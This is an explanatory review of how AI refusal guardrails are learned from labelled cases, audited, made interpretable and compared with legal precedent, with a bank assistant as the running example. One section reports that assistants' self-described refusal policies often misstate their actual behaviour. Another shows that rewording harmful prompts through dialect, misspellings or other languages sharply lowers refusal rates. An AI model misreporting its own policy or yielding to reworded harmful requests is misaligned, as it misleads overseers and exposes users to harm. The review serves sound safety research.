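Kim and colleagues tested LiSA on three benchmarks. PrivacyLens+ and ConFaide+ are about whether sharing information is appropriate, and AgentHarm is about harmful tasks for AI agents. The simulations lasted five days on AgentHarm and ten on the others, with 50 or 60 requests a day. After each day, LiSA learned from its mistakes, and the researchers scored it on a fixed set of cases that it never learned from. They repeated every simulation with five random seeds.

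Kim and colleagues compared LiSA with an unchanged guardrail and three other methods that use the same reports. *AGrail* keeps a safety checklist, and *Synapse* retrieves similar corrected cases. *ReasoningBank* writes broad policies but has no local rules or gate. Its original version learns from complete records of successes and failures, which were not available here, so they tested an adapted version.

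The table shows the average F1 score across the three benchmarks on the last day, with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite as the guardrail. F1 here is the average of the scores for ALLOW and REFUSE.

| System | Correct labels | 10% of labels flipped | 20% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |
| ReasoningBank (adapted) | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| Synapse | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
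| AGrail | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.832 |
| no adaptation | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |

With correct labels, broad policies account for most of the improvement. Local rules also help, since LiSA's score falls to 0.931 without them. Removing only the gate barely changes the average (0.959), but results vary more between seeds.

The gate matters much more when labels are wrong. When a fifth of the labels are flipped, LiSA scores 0.854 without the gate, about the same as ReasoningBank. A gate based on the observed share of correct decisions raises LiSA's score to 0.883, and one based on the Beta score raises it to 0.917. One wrong report can become a policy that affects many later decisions, so requiring several supporting reports prevents some of the damage.

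The quality of the writing model matters too. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with the smaller Gemini 3 Flash lowered the score from 0.962 to 0.941, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lowered it to 0.915. LiSA scored higher than that, 0.925, with the strongest writer even without local rules or a gate. The writer runs only when there are mistakes to learn from, while the guardrail checks every request, so an operator who wants to save money is better off with a cheaper guardrail and a stronger writer.

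Kim and colleagues tested LiSA only in simulation, not in a live service, where reports may be late or reflect changing expectations. Their simulation also feeds back every mistake the guardrail makes, but real users would not report them all. A customer may well complain if the bank refuses to answer a question about debt, but may be pleased with improper investment advice and not report it.

This imbalance could make the gate ineffective. Suppose the bank's assistant makes ten over-refusals and ten unsafe compliances, and customers report five of the first and none of the second. The larger model receives only refusals that should have been answers, so it is likely to write policies that recommend ALLOW. Each policy starts with five supports and no contradictions, which gives it a score of 0.61, and it passes. A higher threshold would only delay the problem, because the unsafe compliances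 that contradict these policies would still go unreported. The bank would need to add mistakes found by its own staff, for example through random checks of answered requests.

LiSA's policies also only advise the guardrail, so its decisions can still contradict a policy that passed the gate. *SafePyramid* (2026) finds current models "far from reliable" at applying safety policies given in a prompt. LiSA's scores therefore measure the policies and the guardrail together, and the same policies might need retesting with a new guardrail.

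### Labels that change while the policy takes shape

The labelling errors discussed so far have been accidental. Cisco, which sells security products for companies that use AI, argues that the person responsible for a new policy often works out where the boundary lies while labelling, so early labels follow a different standard from later ones. Cisco calls such labels "a moving target", and a policy that a program derives from them will contain the same inconsistency.

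At the bank, an officer might label 30 debt questions over two weeks. In the first week she treats them as investment advice and marks 15 "refuse", but in the second she changes her mind and marks 15 "answer". The log shows a refusal rate of 0.5, and a learner may separate the two halves by something irrelevant that changed between the weeks, such as a new savings product. To find the cause, the bank can ask her to label the early cases again. If her labels change mostly from "refuse" to "answer", her standard has moved, since random slips would usually occur in both directions. The bank needs to record the date of each label to make this check possible.

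Cisco's remedy is a tool called Policy Studio, which asks the policy's owner about patterns instead of individual cases. Its example is also a bank that must not give personal investment advice. An AI assistant reads the draft policy and looks for gaps, such as a failure to cover hypothetical wording like "if you were investing in bonds today". It also applies the draft to real conversations and groups the decisions by the reasoning behind them. In the example, one group contains 31 conversations in which the bank's assistant compared past returns in a way that steered the customer towards an investment. The owner can agree with, disagree with or dismiss the point, and the AI assistant then rewrites the policy.

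Cisco says the work depends on the number of separate judgments in the policy, so ten judgments should take about ten answers, whether the bank has 70 conversations or 70,000. Cisco is describing its own product and publishes no results to support the claim.

Cisco's objection to labels is still reasonable, and it probably applies to any bank writing its first policy. But asking about patterns has its own risks. A single answer can change the outcome for every conversation in a group, including some the owner has not read. The questions can also be leading. For example, the question about hypothetical wording invites the owner to agree by adding that compliance guidance usually treats hypothetical advice as advice.

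People may be able to decide cases without being able to state the policy. This is the best reason for learning from cases, and also a reason to doubt answers to general questions. The bank could use each method to correct the other by settling the main questions first, then having staff label a fresh sample without seeing the policy's verdicts. Disagreements would show where the general answers do not match what staff think about real requests.

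Another way to find unclear passages is to reword them. *CoPE* (2025) describes how its developers wrote a content policy by hand, had a language model reword it without changing its meaning, and ran an automated labelling system with both versions. When the labels differed, people examined the case and resolved the ambiguity. This method saves them from reading clear cases, but it cannot find a mistake that both versions share. If both versions treat every debt question as investment advice, the labels will match and nobody will review those cases.

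In *PolicyBank*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026) use corrections to repair a written policy before an agent goes into service. They introduced gaps into the policies of a benchmark for agents that use tools. Systems that treated the written policy as correct almost never succeeded on the affected tasks, because they followed the flawed text. PolicyBank revises its interpretation of the policy after each correction, and closed up to 82% of the gap between its starting performance and a human's. The corrections came from a test with known right answers, but Cisco's policy owner is undecided and would not yet have such answers.

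### A policy without labelled cases

An operator with no decided cases could have a model research the policy instead. In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a language model a one-sentence definition of a type of harmful content and access to a search engine. The model writes search queries and extracts rules from the results, with a supporting quotation for each. It then removes duplicates and sorts the rules into sections. It repeats the process three times. A second model then uses the finished policy to classify content.

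On a public benchmark of harmful text, the researched policies raised the average F1 score from 0.752 to 0.792 with one reader model, and from 0.810 to 0.831 with another, compared with the definition alone. When Wu and colleagues instead put six labelled examples in the prompt, three safe and three unsafe, the scores fell to 0.707 and 0.741. This suggests that a few random cases are a poor substitute for a policy. It isn't evidence against learning rules from cases, because nobody turned the examples into rules.

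The second test used advertisements, which had to comply with an advertising company's internal policy. The researchers replaced one section of that policy at a time.

| Section of the policy | Misleading content | Financial claims | Exploitative images | Offensive content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| removed | 0.727 | 0.509 | 0.782 | 0.786 |
| one-sentence definition | 0.701 | 0.544 | 0.885 | 0.786 |
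| written from web research | 0.740 | 0.597 | 0.920 | 0.821 |
| written by experts | 0.779 | 0.877 | 0.908 | 0.964 |

Web research did about as well as the experts on exploitative images, but on financial claims it provided only about a quarter of the benefit of the experts' section. Wu and colleagues explain that the financial section depends on the company's compliance language and exact disclaimers, which a search engine cannot find. The bank's policy is similar. Web research could supply the legal definition of investment advice, but not the bank's decision to be stricter than the law or its view of debt questions. Those must come from the bank's staff, through a written policy or their decisions on cases.

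How useful a rule sounds is also a poor guide to whether it will work. Three senior reviewers rated how useful each researched rule would be to the company. The rules on financial claims received the top mark in 74% of ratings, the highest share of the four sections, even though that section fell furthest behind the experts' version. The reviewers agreed with one another slightly less than they would have by chance.

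Some rules are plainly unsuitable. One is that sexual messages often use few first-person pronouns and many second-person ones. It came from a newspaper article that compared the language of sex offenders with that of decoys. As a refusal rule, it could cover a harmless question such as "Can you help your customers open an account?" Testing the rule on a handful of labelled cases would have revealed the problem, so an operator that drafts its policy from research still needs some labelled cases.

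### From experiments to products

Developers have used decided cases to improve written policies for several years. Wu and colleagues say that OpenAI described such a process in 2023, in which GPT-4 labelled content under a draft policy, explained where its labels differed from human ones and suggested clarifications. The policy's designers wrote the draft, and the cases only helped refine it. LiSA does derive policies from cases, and many of its researchers work at Google Cloud, but they tested it on benchmarks and did not use it to set a Google assistant's refusal policy. Neither account describes a laboratory deriving its own assistant's refusal policy from decided cases.

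*External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) describes a content moderation system that comes closer to writing rules from cases. The system, at Qiyuan Tech, checks about 12 billion tokens of text a day. People fixed the categories of harm in advance, and an automated process then turned about 300,000 labelled examples into more than 105,000 short pieces of guidance. Each piece describes when it applies, a common mistake and the correct decision. For every new request, the system retrieves the ten most relevant pieces and puts them in the prompt.

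Sun and Zhang used 1,500 new cases, 934 risky and 566 harmless, to compare this with other uses of the guidance. The counts in the table are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

| Guidance in the prompt | Exact category correct | Risky cases missed | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 46.7% | 40 | 36 |
| random pieces | 57.0% | 85 | 25 |
| one short summary for all requests | 69.4% | 50 | 29 |
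| ten retrieved pieces | 82.1% | 11 | 40 |

Retrieval greatly improves the choice between detailed categories, but it helps less if an operator only needs to decide whether to refuse or answer. Without guidance, the model already separated risky from harmless cases fairly well, making 76 mistakes in 1,500 cases. Retrieval reduced that to 51: the model missed 29 fewer risky cases but flagged four more harmless ones. Those extra false alarms would matter more in ordinary traffic, which has a much lower share of risky cases than the evaluation set. Using 30 pieces of guidance instead of ten lowered accuracy on the exact category to 79.2%.

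The size of the collection also limits what people can check. At one minute each, reading 105,000 pieces would take 1,750 hours. If a decision is disputed, a reviewer can read the ten pieces in its prompt, but would struggle to find two pieces elsewhere in the collection that contradict each other.

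## Does a readable rule show why a request was refused?

A reviewer at Qiyuan Tech can read all ten pieces of guidance in a prompt without learning which of them, if any, changed the model's decision. An operator might want a rule to have three separate properties: people can understand it, they can predict decisions from it, and it produces those decisions.

A rule can have some of these properties without the others. The bank's staff understand "refuse if (R and O) or (R and P)", and their program executes it. But they may not be able to predict its decision on "My sister swears by the Alder Growth Fund. Thoughts?", because that depends on whether the program marks R as true. If the bank instead used a trained classifier that happened to refuse nearly the same requests as the rule, staff could predict most of its decisions from the rule, even though the classifier doesn't use the rule and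 may depart from it on the next unusual request.

When a program executes a rule, the third property is guaranteed, given the values of the predicates. But the assistant's main model may still decline a request because of its own safety training, even when the rule's result was "answer". The bank should therefore record which component refused.

### Can people understand rules and predict from them?

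How well people understand rules depends partly on their form. Researchers at Stanford tested this on 47 students from a data mining course, all familiar with if-then statements. Each student saw one of two models that assigned patients to six diseases. One was a *decision set*, in which every rule makes sense on its own, as "R and O" does, and the other was an ordered list, in which a rule applies only if all the earlier ones fail. The students described in their own words the patients with a given disease, then answered true-or-false questions about invented patients.

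| | Decision set | Ordered list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct descriptions | 81% | 17% |
| Average time for a correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| Correct true-or-false answers | 97% | 82% |

The models had about the same number of rules (12 and 11), but students who saw the list often forgot that a later rule depends on the earlier ones. Readers could make the same mistake with CN2's ordered list for the bank, because "if O, refuse" is wrong on its own. Different algorithms produced the two models, though, so the ordering may not explain the whole difference.

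Rules are not always easier to use than weights. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, had 340 people predict how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms, over 27,600 trials. Participants saw a decision tree, a set of weights, or both. The tree was more helpful for mushrooms and the weights for wines, whose attributes have simpler, more linear effects. Participants' predictions were also significantly less accurate when they had to recall the tree instead of reading it, so the bank's officers should probably keep the policy on screen.

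Participants did worse when they had to alter one attribute to change the network's decision. A refused customer who wants to know what would have been acceptable faces the same task. The tree in this experiment only approximated the network, so even someone who read it perfectly would sometimes have predicted the wrong result.

Stating a rule is also different from predicting with it. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants tried to work out how an AI system used peaks and troughs to classify unfamiliar time series, with explanations that were correct 55% to 100% of the time. Fourteen participants could state the rule when the explanations were 100% correct, 17 at 85%, four at 70% and two at 55%. Of the 14 who had fully correct explanations, 12 also predicted at least 80% of the system's outputs, while the other two could state the rule but applied it less well.

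Some rule models are too large to understand. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) gives the example of a decision tree that has to separate points on either side of the line y = x. Each test in the tree compares one number with a fixed value, so the tree can only approximate the diagonal with a staircase of if-then rules. A bank would have this problem if it wanted to flag customers who plan to invest more than they have saved. The single predicate "the amount exceeds the user's savings" expresses the idea, but a learner without that predicate might need dozens of thresholds. A person could trace every decision through those thresholds without noticing that together they compare the amount with the savings.

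Even a short path through a tree can mislead. Suppose the bank writes its rule as a tree that tests O first, then P if O is false, and R last. The customer who asked about first-time investors (pattern 101) would follow the path "not O, P, R, refuse". This suggests that the bank refused partly because the question was not about the customer's own money, but it would have refused either way. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) cites earlier work showing that a path can contain any number of redundant conditions. The bank should tell the customer only the conditions that are enough to guarantee the refusal, which here are R and P.

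### Do readable models help people catch mistakes?

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether seeing how a model works helps people notice when it goes wrong. They ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated apartment prices with help from a formula that added up weighted features. The formula had either two features or eight, and only some participants could see the weights. Everyone saw the same predictions.

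As expected, people who saw the weights of the two-feature formula were best at predicting its output. But they did not follow its predictions more closely, even though doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate. They were also no better at catching its mistakes. For a test apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the formula's prediction was much too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this prediction less than people who could not.

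The likely reason is information overload. When the researchers added a note pointing out the unusual apartments, the difference between the groups almost disappeared. In another experiment, participants made their own estimates before seeing the formula, and those who then saw the weights corrected the formula's mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments.

The results come from members of the public estimating prices, so they may not carry over to compliance officers reviewing refusals. As easy precautions, the bank can still have officers decide a case before they see the rule's decision and have the program flag requests with rare patterns.

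### When a stated rule does not produce the decision

Mittal compared four assistants' stated policies with their behaviour and found that a language model's account of its own policy may not describe what it does. Mittal asked each assistant five questions about every category of harm, covering its default response, its exceptions and whether the framing of a request mattered. The last question asked for the policy in one sentence. For some categories, o4-mini refused to describe its policy.

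In most of the mismatches between stated policy and behaviour, from 64% to 87% depending on the assistant, the assistant complied after claiming that it always refused. DeepSeek-V3.1 had claimed this about religious proselytising, but complied with all ten test prompts, including one for a Facebook post promoting Hinduism. Its behaviour here seems more sensible than its stated rule. Risky financial advice, the category closest to the bank's policy, was also among those with the lowest agreement. Mittal acknowledges that the structured questions may have pushed the assistants towards stricter commitments than they would otherwise have made, so the interview may account for some of the gap.

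Models do better when they only have to predict a single decision. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, then sent them the same requests in new conversations. With two rewordings of each request included, accuracy ranged from 80.0% for Llama 3.1 405B to 95.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On requests that a model refused inconsistently, accuracy fell to between 56% and 79%. Accuracy also depended on the definition of refusal, with GPT-5.2 scoring 88.9% when partial refusals counted but 56.8% when only full refusals did. A customer would learn little from even a correct prediction, because it doesn't include a reason.

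Researchers can instead infer a model's rules from its decisions. Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, did this for two guardrails, Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard. Their method has four steps:

1. For each text, a separate language model lists concepts that support or oppose the guardrail's verdict.
2. A program called LIME estimates which words in the text most affected the verdict.
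3. A model discards any concept that these words do not support. The remaining concepts form a local rule, such as "harmful BECAUSE it asks how to make a weapon DESPITE the video game context", for a question about Minecraft.
4. A program groups similar concepts from many texts and replaces each group with a more general one, after checking that the specific concepts imply it.

On HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, the resulting rules agreed with the guardrails on 95% to 98% of texts. But these collections contain only harmful prompts, so a rule that labelled everything harmful would also have scored well. On four collections that mix harmful and harmless texts, agreement ranged from 57% to 84%.

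Another result suggests that the rules miss something important. When Gajcin and colleagues surrounded texts from OpenAI's moderation data with unrelated material, Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, while the extracted rules' accuracy rose by 4. They count this as robustness, which would be useful if the rules were meant to replace the guardrail. But the rules fall short as an explanation of the guardrail, because an explanation should also account for its mistakes.

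The rules were also hard to use. Eighteen of the researchers' colleagues used either these rules or those from an older method to predict a guardrail's verdict on ten prompts. Their predictions were right 60% of the time with these rules and 58% with the older method's, a difference that was not statistically significant. Since nobody made predictions without rules, the study cannot show whether either set helped.

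A guardrail can also explain its decision by marking words in the prompt. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes LEG, which labels a prompt safe or unsafe and marks the words that supposedly explain the label. In a request for help hacking into an account and stealing personal data, LEG marks "hack", "steal" and "personal data". Its largest version has only 304 million parameters.

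LEG's verdict and its marked words come from two classifiers that share a network, so the design does not guarantee that the words determine the verdict. To test the connection, Islam and Surdeanu masked the words LEG had most confidently marked as unsafe, then ran LEG again. The table shows F1 scores on unsafe prompts for the 86-million-parameter version trained on data from the same collection.

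| Words masked | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|
| none | 86.5 | 87.1 |
| 1 | 66.7 | 83.3 |
| 2 | 52.0 | 80.5 |
| 3 | 40.4 | 77.0 |

The large drop on AEGIS2.0 is some evidence that the marked words matter to the verdict. But the published results include no comparison with masking random words, and masking also changes what the prompt asks for. Without "hack", "steal" and "personal data", the example is harmless, so any good classifier should change its verdict. On WildGuardMix, masking three marked words lowers the score only from 87.1 to 77.0, so the verdict must often depend on something else.

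LEG learned which words to mark from GPT-4o-mini. For each training prompt, the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini why the prompt was safe and, separately, why it was unsafe. They used its answers only if it rejected the false assumption in one of those questions. LEG matches the resulting labels much better than LIME does, but this shows only that LEG marks words another model would choose, not that those words caused LEG's verdict. The marked words also aren't a rule, because they don't show which combination of words matters or what exceptions apply.

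### What a predicate can hide

The rule "refuse if the request is harmful" explains almost nothing about a refusal, because it leaves "harmful" undefined. This is true even though anyone can read the rule, a program can execute it, and with a good enough model to assess harm it might fit every labelled case. In the Minecraft example, the guardrail's verdict depended on whether fictional weapons count. PL-Guard also has a predicate for whether a request is harmful, so some of its readable rules depend on a judgement that they do not explain.

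The bank's R has a milder form of the same problem. A customer who wrote "Thoughts?" and was refused would learn that the program had classified the message as asking for a recommendation, but not why it had done so.

The bank could replace R with three narrower predicates, "asks what somebody should do", "asks which option is better" and "asks whether a product is good", and test each one separately. Staff would label a few hundred requests for each predicate and measure how often the program's labels matched their own. They could also ask people who don't know the bank's policy to label the same requests. If their labels match the staff's, the predicate describes the request. If they have to ask what the bank allows before they can label a request, the predicate probably contains the decision that the rule was supposed to explain.

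Narrower predicates make each judgement smaller but don't remove it. Somebody still has to decide whether "Thoughts?" counts as asking if a product is good. The bank could avoid judgement with a predicate such as "contains the word 'recommend'", but that predicate would miss this message. Adding predicates also creates more chances for a grounding error and gives the learner more possible rules to choose from. Some requests are also harmful only as a whole. In the message meant to persuade a grandmother to add somebody to her account, writing to a relative and mentioning an account are each innocent on their own.

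Ambiguous wording causes a related problem when a model reads a policy written in prose. For example, "the user's own money" might or might not include a joint account. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) borrows two remedies from American law. The first is to give the model instructions based on the canons of interpretation, the principles courts use to read statutes. One canon limits a general term at the end of a list to things similar to those listed, so "funds, shares and other products" would probably not include a current account. The second is to revise the rule repeatedly until different readings agree more often, as an agency or legislature might clarify a law.

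The paper reports only "initial promise" for both. They are also meant to make readings consistent, and a consistent reading can still be wrong. A model could exclude joint accounts every time even though the bank meant to include them, so the bank would still need labelled cases to check what its policy means in practice.

### Auditing the bank's rule

The bank's current rule is "refuse if (R and O and not D) or (R and P)", where D means the request is about paying off debt. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 requests in its log have the pattern 111 and 25 have the pattern 101. As before, 100 have the pattern 110, including all 30 debt questions.

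An auditor can start by counting how many requests each part of the rule covers and how often that part is wrong. The third column shows how many requests depend on that part alone.

| Part of the policy | Requests covered | Covered by no other part | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| R and O and not D | 110 | 70 | 2 over-refusals |
| R and P | 65 | 25 | none |
| otherwise answer | 865 | 865 | 2 unsafe compliances |

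Both refusal conditions apply to the 40 requests with the pattern 111, so deleting "R and O and not D" would change 70 decisions, not 110. The lack of errors from "R and P" is also weaker evidence than it seems, because only 25 decisions depend on that condition. A condition that is wrong 11% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors on 25 independent cases.

These counts use the predicate values that staff assigned. The auditor should repeat the counts with the program's values, because the program may make mistakes that staff did not. If the rule makes 4 errors with the staff's values and 40 with the program's, the bank should improve the grounding before it changes the rule.

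Next, the auditor traces each condition to the cases behind it. "Not D" is in the rule because of 28 debt questions that the bank should answer, but it also leads the bank to answer two that it should refuse. None of the 30 debt questions names a product, so the log doesn't show whether to refuse "Should I sell my holding in the Alder Growth Fund to pay off my credit card?" The bank would refuse it under the current rule, because R and P are true, but would answer it under "Refuse if R and not D and (O or P)", which fits the log equally well. Staff need to decide the case themselves, and they will probably want to refuse because it concerns the sale of an investment.

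The auditor can then write pairs of requests that differ in one predicate. Four predicates give 16 patterns and 32 such pairs. Under the current rule, the decision should change in 10 pairs and stay the same in the other 22. "Should I use my savings to pay off my credit card?" and "Should I use my savings to buy shares?" differ in D, so the program should answer the first and refuse the second. Naming a fund in the second question makes P true as well, but the program should still refuse. The auditor can leave out any patterns that never occur in practice.

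When a program executes the rule, a wrong result in one of these tests points to a grounding error. When a language model reads the policy, it may instead have identified the facts correctly and then misapplied the policy. Recording the model's answer on each predicate separately would help, although the model may not have used those answers to reach its decision. Deleting a condition from the prompt, as Li, Zhao and Xiao did with LPG, tests more directly whether the condition affects the verdict.

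Finally, the auditor compares versions. Adding "not D" to the original rule changed only the decisions on the 30 debt questions. When a rule is executed, no other decision can change as long as the grounding stays the same. But a new sentence in a prose policy may affect requests unrelated to debt, so the bank has to run both versions on the whole log and read every case where they differ. It should also run the old version twice, since a model may not give the same verdict each time.

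### Should the bank publish its rules?

If the bank published its rules, customers could avoid pointless requests and dispute bad decisions, and outsiders could check whether the policy was reasonable. But publication would also give people a reason to reword requests to fall outside the rules. Rewording is not always a problem. A customer who asks how two funds differ, instead of which one to buy, may be happy with a factual answer, in which case the policy has worked. The bank should worry about people who change the wording but still get the advice it meant to withhold.

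Keeping a policy secret does not prevent this. Mittal tested the four assistants on clearly harmful prompts and on versions of the same prompts with altered wording, including dialect, misspellings and other languages. None of the assistants had a published rule that someone could exploit.

| Assistant | Original prompts refused | Altered prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 67% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 66% | 14% |
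| Llama-3.3-70B | 56% | 19% |
| o4-mini | 94% | 75% |

The real drop in refusals may be smaller than the measured one. A program first looked for 48 refusal phrases and counted a long reply without any of them as compliance. The published examples of these phrases are all in English, so the program may have missed refusals in other languages. The experiment also doesn't show how much further refusals would fall if people knew the rules.

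The bank could publish the policy and its reasons, tell a refused customer which condition applied, and show the thresholds and the tests that ground each predicate only to auditors. Marking the particular words that led to a refusal, as LEG does, would help an honest customer understand how their request was misread, but it would also show a dishonest one which words to change. For requests that could lead to serious physical harm, an operator has good reason to explain refusals in less detail than a bank does for investment advice.

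The bank can also make rewording less useful by adding predicates about things other than the request, such as verified account details or the assistant's answer.

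## Why write rules instead of consulting past cases?

The bank could also manage without a rule. When a new request arrives, its program could find the most similar cases among the 1,000 already decided and follow their labels. Common-law courts, such as those in England, do something like this with *precedents*, earlier decisions that later courts have to respect. The bank would not have to find a general condition, but its program would have to compare requests on the features that matter. "Should I use my savings to pay off my credit card?" and "Should I use my savings to buy shares?" share most of their words, yet the bank answers one and refuses the other.

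### When does a precedent settle a new case?

Kevin Ashley's HYPO (1980s) and Vincent Aleven's CATO (1990s) are programs that compare legal cases by their *factors*, facts that each favour one side. The bank's predicates can serve as factors. R, O and P favour refusing, and D, the debt predicate, favours answering. Suppose staff add S, "the sum is small", which also favours answering.

*Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) describes how CATO builds arguments from factors. If a customer cites a question that the bank answered, the bank can cite a refused question that matches the new question at least as well. It can also *distinguish* the customer's case by pointing to a difference that favours refusal. The customer may then reply that another factor cancels the difference, but only if CATO's hierarchy puts both factors under a common heading.

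People can argue like this without learning whether the precedent settles the matter. The philosopher John Horty gave two tests for that, which *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) sets out formally. Under the stricter one, the *result model*, a precedent binds any new case that is at least as strong for the same outcome. If the bank answered an earlier request, it must answer a new one when

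- the new request has every factor for answering that the earlier one had, and
- it has no factor for refusing that the earlier one lacked.

The other test is the *reason model* from Horty's *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (2011). It builds on Grant Lamond's argument in *Do precedents create rules?* (2005) that a precedent creates a reason for later decisions instead of a rule. Staff record a reason with each decision, and only the factors in that reason have to reappear in the new request. The second condition stays the same.

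Suppose the bank has answered "Should I use £40 of my savings to pay off my store card?", where R and O weigh against D and S, and staff gave D as their reason. The last two columns of the table show what this precedent requires under each model.

| New request | For refusing | For answering | Result model | Reason model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "My brother owes £40 on a store card. Should he pay it off?" | R | D, S | answer | answer |
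| "Should I use £2,000 of my savings to pay off my credit card?" | R, O | D | open | answer |
| "Should I sell my holding in the Alder Growth Fund to pay off my credit card?" | R, O, P | D | open | open |

The £2,000 question does not involve a small sum, so under the result model it is a weaker case for answering than the store-card question, and staff may decide it either way. Under the reason model they must answer it, because the store-card decision established that D outweighs R and O together. Refusing the new question on the basis of R and O would reverse that order.

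The question about selling the fund is open because no decision has weighed D against P. Staff may refuse it, but they have to include P in their reason.

A single precedent settles far fewer cases than a rule would. The five factors have 32 combinations. The store-card decision settles 4 of them under the result model and 8 under the reason model, while the rule "answer if D" would settle 16. The eight combinations that the rule adds to the reason model's all involve a named product, and nobody at the bank has yet considered such a case.

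Precedents and rules are closer than this suggests. *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, also by Horty, proves that the reason model is equivalent to an account in which each decision creates a rule, which later courts may narrow as long as it still gives the old results in the old cases. If staff refuse the question about selling the fund, they can describe this as ranking P above D, or as narrowing "answer if D" to "answer if D and not P".

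### What if the past decisions conflict?

The original reason model assumes that past decisions are consistent, but the bank's are not. The 30 debt questions in its log all have the factors R, O and D, yet staff answered 28 and refused two, including the one about the pension and the mortgage.

Canavotto (2022), in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, develops a version that allows such conflicts. A new decision may repeat an old contradiction but must not add another. She proves that at least one decision is always permitted, so staff never face two contradictory obligations.

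Suppose staff answered the credit-card question because of D and refused the pension question because of R and O. They could then either answer or refuse another question with exactly those three factors. If the sum is also small, they must answer, because the pension case doesn't support refusing a request with two factors in its favour. If the request names a product instead, they must refuse, because the credit-card case doesn't support answering a request with three factors against it. So the conflicting decisions settle the question about selling the fund, which the store-card decision left open.

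This depends on having the right factors. Staff probably refused the pension question because it meant reducing an investment. If they recorded that as a factor and gave it as their reason, the two decisions would no longer conflict. The question about selling the fund would also have that factor, so staff would still have to refuse it, but for a better reason.

When both outcomes are permitted, Canavotto suggests counting the precedents that support and oppose each one. For a plain debt question, 28 precedents support answering and two oppose it, so the count favours answering. But the count ignores penalties. A 22 to 8 split would still favour answering, even though a person should decide under the bank's thresholds.

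Courts can also resolve conflicts between precedents by the date of each decision and the rank of the court that made it. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) models such conflicts. The bank could likewise prefer recent decisions, which would help if an officer's standard had changed while she was labelling. It could also let the head of compliance overrule an officer.

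### A written policy or a hundred examples?

All of this requires staff to choose factors and a program to ground them. A language model could instead read the past cases directly and judge how similar they are to the new one. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with giving the model a written policy. Their benchmark, ModerationBench, has 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, many with images. Two of the researchers labelled every post by hand, and a third settled most of their disagreements.

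The written policy given to a model contained 177 rules, about 3,000 words in all. The researchers based it on Bluesky's published guidelines and label definitions, not on past decisions. Bluesky doesn't publish its moderators' detailed instructions, so the researchers had a language model draft those from other documents.

With examples, a model received ten posts for each type of violation, as labelled by Bluesky's moderation service, and ten safe posts. The violating posts were those most typical of each type, which worked best. The table shows F1 scores on 1,000 random posts.

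| Model | Written policy | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Bluesky's own system scored 0.22. Only 2.7% of the random posts were unsafe, so small differences in score mean little. Gemini's scores of 0.60 and 0.59 differ by about one false alarm. Gemma changed more. Judging by its published rates, the examples helped it find about six more unsafe posts but raised its false alarms from about 22 to 48.

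Using examples is also slower and more expensive. Gemma ran about 6.5 times more slowly with them, and labelling the benchmark cost 2.7 times as much with Gemini and 32 times as much with GPT-5.6. Much of the extra work came from processing images, so the difference should be smaller for a bank's text messages.

Surprisingly, the models did much worse when shown the past cases most similar to each new post than when shown the same typical cases every time. They flagged too many posts, often as rude. One likely reason is that the search covered only posts that Bluesky had labelled as violations. For a harmless joke, the models would see the most similar offensive jokes but no similar jokes that moderators had allowed. Searches of the bank should return answered requests as well as refused ones.

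The written policy had weaknesses too. When Majumdar and colleagues asked models to cite the rules behind their decisions on posts that Bluesky had moderated, Gemma never cited 50.3% of the 177 rules. Some of those rules, such as the ones on copyright, were unlikely to apply to the sample. When Gemma and another model, Qwen3.5, disagreed about a post, they also tended to cite different rules. For posts that one labelled rude and the other safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen more often cited the exceptions. Two of the researchers then judged which model had decided better, and they agreed only slightly more often than chance.

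This is indirect evidence about the bank, because the models were moderating other people's posts and no system in the comparison had learned its rules from cases. The examples also contained errors, since the researchers judged only 83.7% of a sample of Bluesky's flagged posts to be unsafe.

### Letting past cases vote

A system can also take the decision away from the language model altogether. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, describe one from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company:

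1. A model called NoteCap writes a structured description of a new post. It records the topic, the main claim and the type of expression, and copies suspicious passages word for word.
2. Another model converts the description into a list of numbers, and a program finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000.
3. Each of the 16 has its own similarity threshold. If the new post is at least that similar, the case casts one vote for its label.
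4. The label with the most votes wins, and average similarity breaks ties. If no case reaches its threshold, a person reviews the post.

Using NoteCap's descriptions made decisions much more accurate. On 2,000 posts, half of them safe, decisions were correct for 88% of safe posts and 85% of unsafe ones with the descriptions, compared with 69% and 65% when the original content was converted directly into numbers. However, the company had to train NoteCap on 100,000 annotated posts.

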